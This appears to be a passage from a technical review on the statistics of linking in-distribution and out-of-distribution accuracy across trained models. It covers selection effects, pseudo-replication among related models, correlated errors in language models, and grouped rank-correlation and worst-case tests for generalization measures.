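Teney and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other datasets, which they say they chose without knowing what pattern to expect. They used standard training or common variants, such as balancing the classes, instead of the diversity method. They recorded both accuracies after every epoch, with ten random seeds.

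| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime paper abstracts | Assign abstracts from another period to 172 categories | Inverse |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart when their usual backgrounds are swapped | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Clear trade-off after fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when only the last layer is trained |
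| WildTime hospital records | Predict whether a patient will soon be readmitted | Mostly positive |
| WildTime yearbook portraits | Classify portraits from another period as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |

They count four of the five datasets as showing inverse patterns to some extent. The yearbook portraits are a weak case, since the overall relation is positive. Waterbirds is synthetic, and its makers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is also the accuracy on the worst-performing group, which is more sensitive to spurious features than average accuracy is. The paper abstracts are the most convincing of the five, because that shift comes only from the passage of time.

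### The cost of choosing models by ID accuracy

For each training run, Teney and colleagues marked the epochs with the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy. On the paper abstracts and Waterbirds, these epochs showed a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, both within each training method and between methods. A team that relied on ID accuracy could therefore stop training at the wrong time and pick the wrong method.

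A study that selects models by their accuracy on the training distributions can't detect a trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, because it discards any model that gave up ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues give the example of *Back-to-Bones* (Angarano and colleagues, 2022), which compared image-recognition architectures and selected models this way. It also trained every model for a fixed, large number of epochs, although networks often lose robustness as fine-tuning goes on.

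*Spawrious* (2023) is another example. Lynch and colleagues tuned every method for ID accuracy and found no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. But all their methods scored 98–99% on ID data, and such a narrow range would by itself make a correlation hard to find. If the standard deviation of ID accuracy were a tenth of its value in a wider pool, a correlation of 0.8 in the wider pool would shrink to 0.13.

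In-distribution (ID) accuracy may still be the best available guide for choosing a model. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) trains networks on some combinations of attributes and tests them on others. Choosing models by ID accuracy usually worked better than choosing them by accuracy on one combination held out of training, but the models chosen by ID accuracy were still on average 9.26% less accurate than the best possible choices.

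*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) cites studies that found positive, zero and negative correlations, and concludes that validation data from one distribution is not, in general, a reliable basis for selecting a model for another. It therefore studies how to choose models by labeling selected examples from the target data, which a team preparing for an unknown shift does not have.

### Searching for test images that reverse the trend

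Teney and colleagues varied the models and kept the test sets fixed. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead kept a large pool of models fixed and searched each OOD test set for examples on which the models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table that records which models classify which test examples correctly. It gives each of the d examples a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and minimizes

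$$\text{corr}(\text{acc}_{D},\ \text{acc}_{D'}^{\,s}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is Pearson's correlation across models between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples, after the probit transformation. The second keeps the total weight close to S, the target number of examples. The search used 60% of the models, and another 20% were used to choose its settings. The reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

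The table gives results for four test sets. The subset is the largest that Salaudeen and colleagues list with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

| OOD test set | Share of examples in the subset | Pearson, full set | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
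| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |

Only the chest X-rays had a reversing subset larger than half of the test set. The share was smallest in PACS, a set of pictures in different artistic styles, where the largest such subset contained 6% of the examples.

The trend on a subset with more than three quarters of the examples can be opposite to the overall trend if the trend on the remaining examples is steep enough. Suppose that when ID accuracy rises by 10 points, accuracy falls by 2 points on 77% of the X-rays and rises by 20 points on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises by about 3 points (−1.5 + 4.6). A strong negative correlation on a subset may therefore reflect only a small loss of accuracy, because a correlation doesn't measure how steep a trend is.

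Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with Spearman's coefficient, which is less sensitive to outliers. Their figures support this for the chest X-rays and CivilComments. For hospital 5, though, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a few models with extreme accuracies probably produce the negative Pearson correlation.

The full Camelyon17 results also differ from those of earlier studies. Miller and colleagues found no precise trend on this dataset and Teney and colleagues found falling trends, but the Pearson correlation here is 0.99 for one hospital and 0.80 for the other. The pool contains 944 models with many architectures, some trained from scratch and some pretrained. If some of these models are very weak, they would widen the range of both accuracies and raise the Pearson correlation. The lower Spearman correlations, 0.81 and 0.48, are consistent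 with this.

### Are these selections unusual too?

One could object that the new results come from selections at least as artificial as those they are used to criticize. Teney and colleagues chose the settings of their diversity method to give a wide range of ID accuracies, and few people would deploy the resulting classifiers. OODSelect searches for test examples that show the pattern it is then used to report. It does this using knowledge of the models, which is close to the case that Miller and colleagues excluded from their proof.

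The objection is weaker against Teney and colleagues. On Camelyon17, the standard classifiers also showed the falling trend, although the diversity method made it clearer, and the experiments on the five further datasets used only ordinary training. But the standard classifiers for each network had similar ID accuracies, so the evidence on Camelyon17 for a trade-off over a wide range of ID accuracy depends on the models trained with the diversity method.

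For OODSelect, the main worry is that the search fits quirks of particular models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- **New models:** The negative correlations appeared among models that the search had not used. When those models also came from different architecture families, the correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held.
- **Random examples:** Random subsets of more than a few examples usually kept the positive correlation.
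- **Difficult examples:** The most frequently misclassified examples mostly gave weaker negative correlations or none. For 10,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 for the chosen images, −0.37 for the hardest and 0.84 for random ones.

These checks make it unlikely that the search found the subsets by chance, though difficulty may explain part of the effect. What the chosen examples have in common is less clear. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a condition from a category of pleural disorders (disorders of the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% in the full set. Most of the other datasets lack the patient or image records needed for a similar comparison.

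The inverse trend also depends on how the models were trained. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that had not been trained on these tasks. On the same subsets, the models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. This doesn't show that such models are robust, since both sets of images may be new to them or both may have been in their training data.

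Neither study can establish how common inverse trends are, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge. A team choosing among ordinary models can reasonably rely on ID accuracy if the line holds for similar models and the team expects the same mix of cases as in the full test set. A hospital that treats mainly pleural disease has less reason to rely on it. The stronger claim that improving ID accuracy always improves OOD accuracy is false if there is even one real counterexample, however unusual the models or test images used to find it.

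## Why fifteen similar models are not fifteen independent observations

Even without confounding or selection effects, a correlation can look much more certain than it is. The usual tests treat every model as an independent observation, but models that share a recipe, a base model or a training run tend to have similar properties and similar accuracies. Counting these models as independent is called pseudo-replication. It makes chance results look significant, though it doesn't bias the correlation in a particular direction.

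### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Call a group of models with shared training a family. The intraclass correlation is the share of a quantity's variance that lies between families:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

At 0, models in the same family are no more alike than models from different families. At 1, they are identical. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity inflates the variance of an average. For families of m models each, it is

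$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative. Suppose a study trains 100 models with each of two recipes, the recipes average 76.1% and 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and different random seeds change the accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The intraclass correlation is then 0.998, and the 200 models provide about as much information as two independent models.

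For a slope or a correlation, the loss depends on both variables. If accuracy follows a line y = a + bx plus an error e, the estimated slope is off by

$$\hat{b} - b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})\,e_i}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Two models push the estimate in the same direction if they share both an unusual property value and an unusual error. Averaged over pairs in the same family, this overlap is proportional to ρₓρₑ, where ρₓ is the intraclass correlation of the property and ρₑ that of the errors. Each model has m − 1 relatives, so the design effect is approximately

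$$1 + (m-1)\rho_x\rho_e$$

The table shows what a family of 15 models is worth.

| ρₓ | ρₑ | Design effect | 15 models count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 15 |

In the top row, the true standard error is about 3.2 times what the ordinary formula gives. In a pool with many such families, a property unrelated to accuracy would test as significant at the 0.05 level about 53% of the time. In the bottom row, the ordinary formula needs no correction because the property varies as much within each family as across the whole pool.

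If families differ in size, m becomes the sum of their squared sizes divided by the number of models. For the seven training categories in Gavrikov and Keuper's pool, m is 10.75. If both intraclass correlations were 0.5, their 48 models would count as about 14 independent models, and a correlation would have to reach about 0.53, instead of 0.29, to be significant.

The formula applies to a pool of several families. Within a single family, whatever the members share is constant and doesn't contribute to the correlation. The 15 adversarially trained networks can therefore show a real trend among themselves, but only for the setup they share.

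### Why the ordinary permutation test fails

The ordinary permutation test shuffles accuracies among all the models. Models in the same family have similar accuracies, and shuffling removes that similarity, so the test underestimates how often a strong correlation would arise by chance.

Suppose there are four families of three identical models, and the family with more of the property always has the higher accuracy. There are 369,600 distinct ways to distribute the 12 accuracies among the models, and only two give a correlation as strong as the observed one, so the test gives p = 0.000005. But there are only four independent observations. Shuffling whole families allows 24 orders, two of which are as extreme, so p is 0.083.

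### Methods for grouped models

Several methods take families into account, but they answer different questions.

**Permuting within families** tests whether the property is related to accuracy among models trained the same way. For the six invented models in the section on confounding, shuffling within each training method allows 3! × 3! = 36 orders. Two of these are as extreme as the data, so p is 0.056. Two families are enough if they are large, but the models within each family must be interchangeable. Adversarially trained networks with different attack budgets are not interchangeable, because the budget is a confounder.

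Permuting whole families, a form of block permutation, tests whether families with more of the property tend to be more accurate. If the families differ in size, researchers can shuffle the family averages.

**The cluster bootstrap** repeatedly draws families at random with replacement, keeps all the models in each, and recomputes the correlation. The spread of the results estimates how much the correlation would change with a different selection of training methods. With few families, the resulting confidence interval is usually too narrow.

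**Leaving one family out** shows whether a single family is responsible for the result. It works with three or more families, but it gives no p-value. Gavrikov and Keuper did part of this when they separately analyzed the 33 models trained without adversarial training.

**A mixed-effects model** estimates one slope for all families while letting each family j have higher or lower accuracy overall:

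$$y_{ij} = a + b\,x_{ij} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

The shifts uⱼ are treated as random draws from a normal distribution. The usual version also assumes they are unrelated to the property. If the training method is a confounder, this assumption fails and the estimate of the slope b includes some of the confounding.

The table shows how little some of these methods can do with two to seven families. The last column gives a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the shifts, as a multiple of its estimate. This is the best case, where the shifts are known exactly.

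| Families | Smallest p from permuting whole families | Distinct bootstrap samples | Samples missing a given family | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 25% | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 10 | 30% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 126 | 33% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 1,716 | 34% | 0.64 to 2.2 |

With two or three families, a permutation test that shuffles whole families cannot reach significance, however strong the pattern. With seven families, a third of the bootstrap samples of families from Gavrikov and Keuper's pool would contain no adversarially trained networks. Adding models to the existing families would not change either result.

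### Species and languages with common ancestors

Biologists and linguists have the same problem, because related species and related languages inherit traits from common ancestors. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) credits the breakthrough to Joseph Felsenstein, who showed in 1985 how to extract independent observations from related species. His method compares species that split from the same ancestor. Whatever they inherited cancels out, and the difference between them reflects only what happened after the split:

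$$\frac{x_i - x_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}$$

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the lengths of the two branches since the split, and dividing by the square root adjusts for the larger differences expected after longer separation. The method then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor and continues down the tree, so n species give n − 1 independent differences. Researchers correlate these differences instead of the original traits.

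*Computational Typology* (2025) explains why linguists don't just use a mixed-effects model with one shift per language family. Such a model ignores the structure inside each family and assumes that dependence is equally strong in all of them. Both problems also apply to trained networks. Networks with attack budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 are probably more similar to each other than either is to one with a budget of zero. The 15 adversarially trained networks also share more of their setup than the contrastive ones do.

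A family tree is easy to draw for models fine-tuned from a common base, but much harder for networks trained from scratch, which may share a training recipe without having a common ancestor. A model trained to imitate another model's outputs also inherits from both its own starting weights and the model it imitates.

### How alike are networks with similar training?

The design effect depends on how strongly the property and the errors cluster, not on the networks' overall similarity. Evidence about similarity still helps researchers decide which models belong in one family.

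Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models with a standard ResNet-50. For each pair, they measured the share of test images that only one of the two models classified correctly, mostly using models with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78%. This share was smallest when only the random seed differed, and grew with changes to the hyperparameters, architecture, training objective and dataset, in that order. Only two models differed in objective alone, so the objective's place in the order is the least certain. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), which compared 69 architectures, also found that changing the seed or hyperparameters matters less than changing the architecture. Fixing the architecture, as Gavrikov and Keuper did, removes one confounder but probably makes the models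 more similar to each other.

Adversarial training can make networks especially alike. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) tested whether two networks are insensitive to the same changes to an image. They started from random pixels and adjusted them until one network's representation of the result almost exactly matched its representation of a real photograph. They then measured how similar the other network's representations of the photographs and the generated images were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

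| Pair of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Shared invariance, in each direction |
|---|---|
| Both standard, different seeds | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Both adversarially trained, different seeds | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| One of each | 0.41 and 0.51 |

An ordinary comparison of internal representations would not have revealed the difference between the top two rows, because it gave similar scores of 0.97 for the standard pair and 0.94 for the adversarially trained pair.

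Nanda and colleagues then compared three variants of adversarial training: the original method, TRADES and MART. The three networks had similar accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, but their shared invariance was mostly about 0.5. The original method and TRADES were more alike. Two networks trained with the original method from different random seeds score above 0.9, so the difference comes from the training variants and not from chance. A pool with several variants would therefore be better evidence about adversarial training in general than 15 networks from one setup.

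Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) made the stronger claim, in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, that robust networks resemble each other whatever their architecture. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found this only partly true. On ImageNet, networks trained against larger adversarial perturbations had more similar representations but agreed less often on the class of an ordinary photograph. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, three of four similarity measures showed no significant trend for ordinary images. The disagreement over classes seems to arise in the last layer, because retraining only that layer made the networks agree more, even though it made them less accurate.

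These results show that a single number can't describe how dependent a set of models is, because networks can have nearly identical representations but much less similar predictions. The two studies of ImageNet models aren't fully independent either, since Klabunde and colleagues took their ImageNet networks from the same published collection as Gavrikov and Keuper's adversarially trained ones.

### Correlated errors in language models

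Language models from different companies are not independent observations, because their mistakes overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are plausible enough that any model might choose them.

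On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture, after adjusting for accuracy, size and other traits. But company names don't reliably show which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

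Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared each of 130 models only with models from other developers, so that copying or continued training within a company would not affect the result. They measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, so a pool of leading models may contain fewer independent observations than a pool of weaker ones, even with one model per developer.

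Studies of pairs of models add another form of pseudo-replication. Kim and colleagues' regression has 60,726 observations, one for each pair of the 349 models, so each model appears in 348 of them. The published standard errors appear to have been calculated as if the pairs were independent. The result for shared architecture would remain significant even if the standard errors were ten times as large, but the result for shared company on Helm, a difference of 2 points, would lose significance if they were 2.5 times as large.

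Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show why the number of pairs is misleading. Suppose that a measurement on models i and j is the sum of an overall mean, a contribution from each model with variance σₐ², and an error specific to the pair with variance σₑ². The average over all pairs of M models then has variance

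$$\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

Doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the number of pairs but only halves the first term. In the study of 38 models and 703 pairs, individual models accounted for 58.6% of the variance in the predictor's ranks. By this formula, an average over the 703 pairs is only about as precise as an average over 32 independent pairs.

Tieman and Markou asked whether models that write differently are less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks. They measured how different two models' writing is by how much space a compression program saves when it compresses their texts together. To estimate the uncertainty, they resampled the 38 models and rebuilt the pairs each time. In simulations with no real association, the resulting intervals excluded zero 3% of the time, within the 5% allowed.

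After adjustment for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. The interval from resampling models excluded zero on only four. The interval for the average, −0.309 to −0.122, treats the ten benchmarks as independent observations. All ten benchmarks used the same 38 models, so this interval omits the uncertainty from the choice of models.

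Tieman and Markou also resampled individual models rather than model families, although the pool includes close relatives, such as two configurations of GPT-5.6-Terra. If related models tend to share both writing habits and mistakes, even the intervals from resampling models are too narrow.

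## Statistics that compare like with like

Resampling whole families of models corrects the estimate of a correlation's uncertainty but does not remove any confounding. To reduce confounding, researchers have to change which models they compare or adjust the scores before comparing them. Several statistics do this, from simple averages within groups to tests that search for the case where a property fails worst.

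### Stratified and partial rank correlation

A stratified rank correlation counts only pairs of models with the same training method. The within-group coefficient of −1 for the six invented models in the section on confounding is an example. This method discards all other pairs, which would be 79% of the pairs in Gavrikov and Keuper's pool. Averaging over groups can also cancel out opposite trends. In that pool, low-frequency bias and ImageNet-C accuracy correlate in opposite directions for the adversarially trained models and the augmentation models, and the two correlations average to only −0.11.

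A partial correlation keeps every model and removes the part of the relationship that a third variable z accounts for:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Each r can be a Pearson or a Spearman correlation. With Pearson, the partial correlation equals the correlation between the residuals (actual minus predicted values) after predicting x and y from z with straight lines. In the six-model example, let z be 0 for standard training and 1 for adversarial training. Spearman's correlation is 0.54 between the property and robustness, and 0.88 between z and each of them. The partial correlation is therefore (0.54 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77) = −1, which matches the trend within each group.

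The formula removes only straight-line dependence on z (or, with ranks, a steady rise or fall). Suppose that at low, medium and high learning rates, a property is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, and robustness is 30%, 60% and 30%. Neither correlates with the learning rate, so the formula subtracts nothing and gives a partial correlation of 1, although the learning rate may be the only cause of both. Treating each learning rate as a separate group avoids this, but requires several models in each group.

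### The granulated Kendall coefficient

A researcher who trains the models can plan the groups in advance. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer. Three values for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks to train on CIFAR-10. The researchers stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise that loss alone could predict how well a network generalizes. They discarded the networks that didn't reach 0.01, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

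They then tested how well more than 40 complexity measures predicted the generalization gap, which is a network's error on held-out data minus its error on the training data. A complexity measure is a property of a model that should be lower in networks that generalize better.

For each hyperparameter i, they formed small groups of networks that differ only in that hyperparameter. In the full grid there are 3⁶ = 729 such groups of three. They calculated Kendall's τ between the measure and the gap in each group and averaged the results to get ψᵢ. The granulated Kendall coefficient is the average over all n hyperparameters:

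$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{\text{groups}} \tau(\text{networks that differ only in } \theta_i), \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi_i$$

where mᵢ is the number of groups. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difference from the plain coefficient with a thought experiment. Imagine a measure that tracks a network's depth perfectly and is random among networks of equal depth. In their data it would have a plain τ of 0.362, which looks respectable, but a Ψ of only 0.11. It can do well on just one of the seven hyperparameters, so its expected Ψ can't exceed 1/7, or about 0.14.

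The hyperparameter that varies within a group can still confound the comparison. Four of the six invented models are an example, if the difference within each training method comes from the number of passes through the data.

| Training | Passes | Property | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Few | 0.2 | 30% |
| Standard | Many | 0.3 | 28% |
| Adversarial | Few | 0.5 | 66% |
| Adversarial | Many | 0.6 | 64% |

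When only the number of passes changes, the property and robustness move in opposite directions, so ψ is −1. When only the training method changes, both rise, so ψ is +1. Ψ averages these two values and is therefore 0, compared with a plain τ of 0.33. But the +1 reflects the confounding that researchers want to remove, so it is more informative to report each ψᵢ separately and disregard the one for the suspected confounder.

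The coefficient also needs models that differ in one choice at a time. Collections of downloaded models rarely contain many such models, because developers usually change the loss, the augmentation and the training length together.

### The conditional mutual information test

Jiang and colleagues used a second test to look for measures that predict generalization even when some of the hyperparameters are known. For each pair of networks, let V_μ be +1 if the first has the higher value of the measure and −1 if it has the lower one. Define V_g in the same way for the generalization gap. Next choose a set S of hyperparameters and group the networks by their values U_S. With two learning rates and two depths, for example, there are four groups. The conditional mutual information is

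$$I(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S) = \sum_{U_S} p(U_S) \sum_{V_\mu, V_g} p(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S)\,\log\frac{p(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S)}{p(V_\mu \mid U_S)\,p(V_g \mid U_S)}$$

It is zero if, within every group, knowing which network has the higher measure gives no information about which has the larger gap. Dividing by the conditional entropy of V_g, which is the most that anything could reveal about it, puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score K is the smallest value over all sets of at most two hyperparameters:

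$$K(\mu) = \min_{|S| \le 2} \frac{I(V_\mu, V_g \mid U_S)}{H(V_g \mid U_S)}$$

The minimum matters because one successful explanation is enough to discredit a measure. The imaginary measure that tracks only depth would score zero once S included depth. A real example is the number of parameters in a network, which depends only on depth and width in this grid and has a K of 0.00.

Sharpness is how sensitive the training loss is to small changes in the weights, and the version in the table scales each change to the size of the weight. The spectral bound and path norm are based on the size of the weights. The last two rows are benchmarks that use the true generalization gap plus random noise with the standard deviation shown.

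| Measure | Plain τ | Ψ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| True gap, noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |
| True gap, noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

Path norm and the imaginary depth measure have similar plain τ, at 0.373 and 0.362. But path norm's Ψ of 0.311 shows that it also predicts the effect of hyperparameters other than depth. Sharpness has the highest Ψ, higher even than that of the true gap with 2 points of noise added. Noise reduces Ψ more than it reduces plain τ because networks that differ in only one hyperparameter often have similar gaps, so a small error can reverse their order.

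The conditional mutual information test does not measure the direction of a relationship. The spectral bound has a higher K than path norm, even though networks with a higher bound generalized better, which is the opposite of what the bound is meant to predict. The bound's normalized information fell from about 0.22 to 0.08 once depth was known, so most of its predictive power came from depth.

A more serious limitation is that S contains at most two hyperparameters. A measure that reflects some combination of three could pass the test without having any effect on generalization. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two to limit computation, but they point out that conditioning on all seven is impossible because each group would contain a single network, leaving no pairs to compare. They also assume that hyperparameters affect generalization only through some measurable property of the network.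 Even under that assumption, a measure could have a high K only because it correlates with the property that affects generalization.

The 2020 contest that supplied Martin and Mahoney's 150 models used the same test. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe conditional mutual information as the basis for all rankings and the granulated coefficient as an approximation that needs less computation. The two measures usually agreed closely in their trials.

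### Judging a measure by its worst case

Averages can hide the cases where a theory of generalization fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argues that such a theory should make reasonable predictions everywhere within its scope, so researchers should judge it by the case where it predicts worst.

They define an environment e as a pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as networks with two and three blocks of layers that are otherwise the same. The sign-error of a measure C is the probability that it ranks two such networks in the wrong order by their generalization gap G:

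$$\text{SE}(e, C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \text{sgn}(G'-G)\,\text{sgn}(C'-C)\big]$$

The average is over random seeds. An error of 0 means the order is always right, 1 means it is always wrong, and random guessing gives 0.5. The robust sign-error is the largest value over all environments. If a measure is always right in nine environments and always wrong in a tenth, its average sign-error is 0.1, equivalent to a Ψ of 0.8, but its robust sign-error is 1.

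Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, using ten seeds for each. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Every measure was wrong for all seeds in at least one environment, so none did better than a coin flip on robust sign-error, which scores each measure by its worst environment.

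Some of these failures would have been hard to see in averages. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data reduces the gap, but a few based on the size of the weights were wrong for some shallow, narrow networks. One sharpness-based measure worked well when depth rose from three to four blocks but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR-10 rather than SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs.

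Before calculating the errors, the researchers removed pairs whose gaps were too similar to rank reliably. With 10,000 test images, their rule drops pairs that differ by less than about 2 percentage points. Of 4,000 environments in which only width changed, just 328 had enough pairs left. Many rankings by width in an unfiltered study are therefore mostly noise. Jiang and colleagues did not filter their pairs this way, so their lower scores for width are hard to interpret.

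The worst case is a severe standard, and it depends on which environments a study includes. With thousands of environments, a single failure gives a useful measure the same score as a useless one. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report how each measure does in the best 90% of environments, and some do fairly well. They accept that a useful theory has a limited scope, and they propose searching for the family of environments in which a measure is reliable rather than rejecting it after one failure.

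They also give an example of a property that predicts error without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary, using the smallest weights that leave a required margin around it. The size of its weights gives a valid bound on its error, but doubling all the weights after training would not change any classification. Training produces larger weights when the classes are harder to separate, so their size is informative only while the training procedure stays the same.

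### Applying the tests to OOD accuracy

Both of these studies concern generalization to new data from the training distribution. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) extended the approach to OOD data in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers on some domains and tested them on others. The domains were handwritten digits at different angles in RotatedMNIST, pictures from different sources in VLCS, and pictures in different styles in PACS. For each combination of training domains, they chose 100 random settings of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and, for the larger networks, dropout.

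They calculated Spearman's correlation between each property and OOD error separately for each combination of training and test domains, then averaged the results. They also fitted regressions that combined each property with ID error, using 70% of the data for fitting and 30% for testing. One version used the same weights for every combination of domains, and the other fitted separate weights for each.

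| Property | Alone | With ID error, shared weights | With ID error, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID error | 0.712 | | |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Path norm | 0.390 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| Distance between training and test features | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Sensitivity to input changes | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Uncertainty on test images | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |

Sharpness and path norm, which did well in the study of ordinary generalization, add almost nothing once ID error is known. The distance between training and test features is useful only with separate weights. With shared weights, adding it makes the predictions worse than using ID error alone. Fitting separate weights requires labeled examples from the new domain, so this method can reveal a relationship but can't predict accuracy on an unseen domain.

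The averages also obscure a failure of the kind that Dziugaite and colleagues warned about. Sensitivity to input changes has an average correlation of 0.42, but the correlation is 0.83 on the rotated digits and about 0 on each of the other two datasets. Vedantam and colleagues compared models trained on the same domains, but learning rate and the other settings varied within each comparison and could have confounded the results by affecting both the property and OOD error.

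Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, used both the granulated coefficient and sign-errors. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of its images. Sharpness usually remained positively correlated with the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. Several properties were poor predictors of the ordinary generalization gap but better predictors of the gap on altered images, though not for every architecture. Measures of calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy) had an average Ψ of 0.355 on corrupted images for one architecture but only 0.044 and 0.092 for the other two.

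The results also depended on which hyperparameter varied. For the architecture with the high calibration score, many properties ranked models no better than chance when the learning rate changed but did much better when weight decay changed. A good average score across hyperparameters would therefore be of little use to a team tuning the learning rate.

The choice of target makes these correlations look stronger. A network can have a small gap simply because it fits its training data badly. When Nakai and colleagues instead used the drop from ordinary test accuracy to accuracy on the altered images as the target, the correlations were generally weaker.

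They also tested how well each property works for choosing a model, scoring each choice by its regret, where 0 is the best available model and 1 the worst. Over 26 sets of candidates, choosing by sharpness gave an average regret of 0.132, compared with 0.178 for ordinary validation accuracy and 0.394 for random choice. The 95% intervals for sharpness and validation accuracy overlap widely (0.084 to 0.188 and 0.111 to 0.255), and they don't account for the architectures or trained networks that many of the sets share. Sharpness is clearly better than random choice here, but the study doesn't establish that it is better than validation accuracy.

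### Effective robustness

Many OOD studies control for ID accuracy instead of for individual training choices. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the nearly straight line that often relates ID and OOD accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, give the calculation. First fit a line to a set of baseline models after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale much as the probit does:

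$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here x is ID accuracy, and expit reverses the transformation. Effective robustness is the residual:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{D'}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_D(f)\big)$$

Suppose the fitted line has w = 1 and b = −0.6. A model with 76% ID accuracy has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.55, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 63.5%. If the model actually reaches 68%, its effective robustness is 4.5 points.

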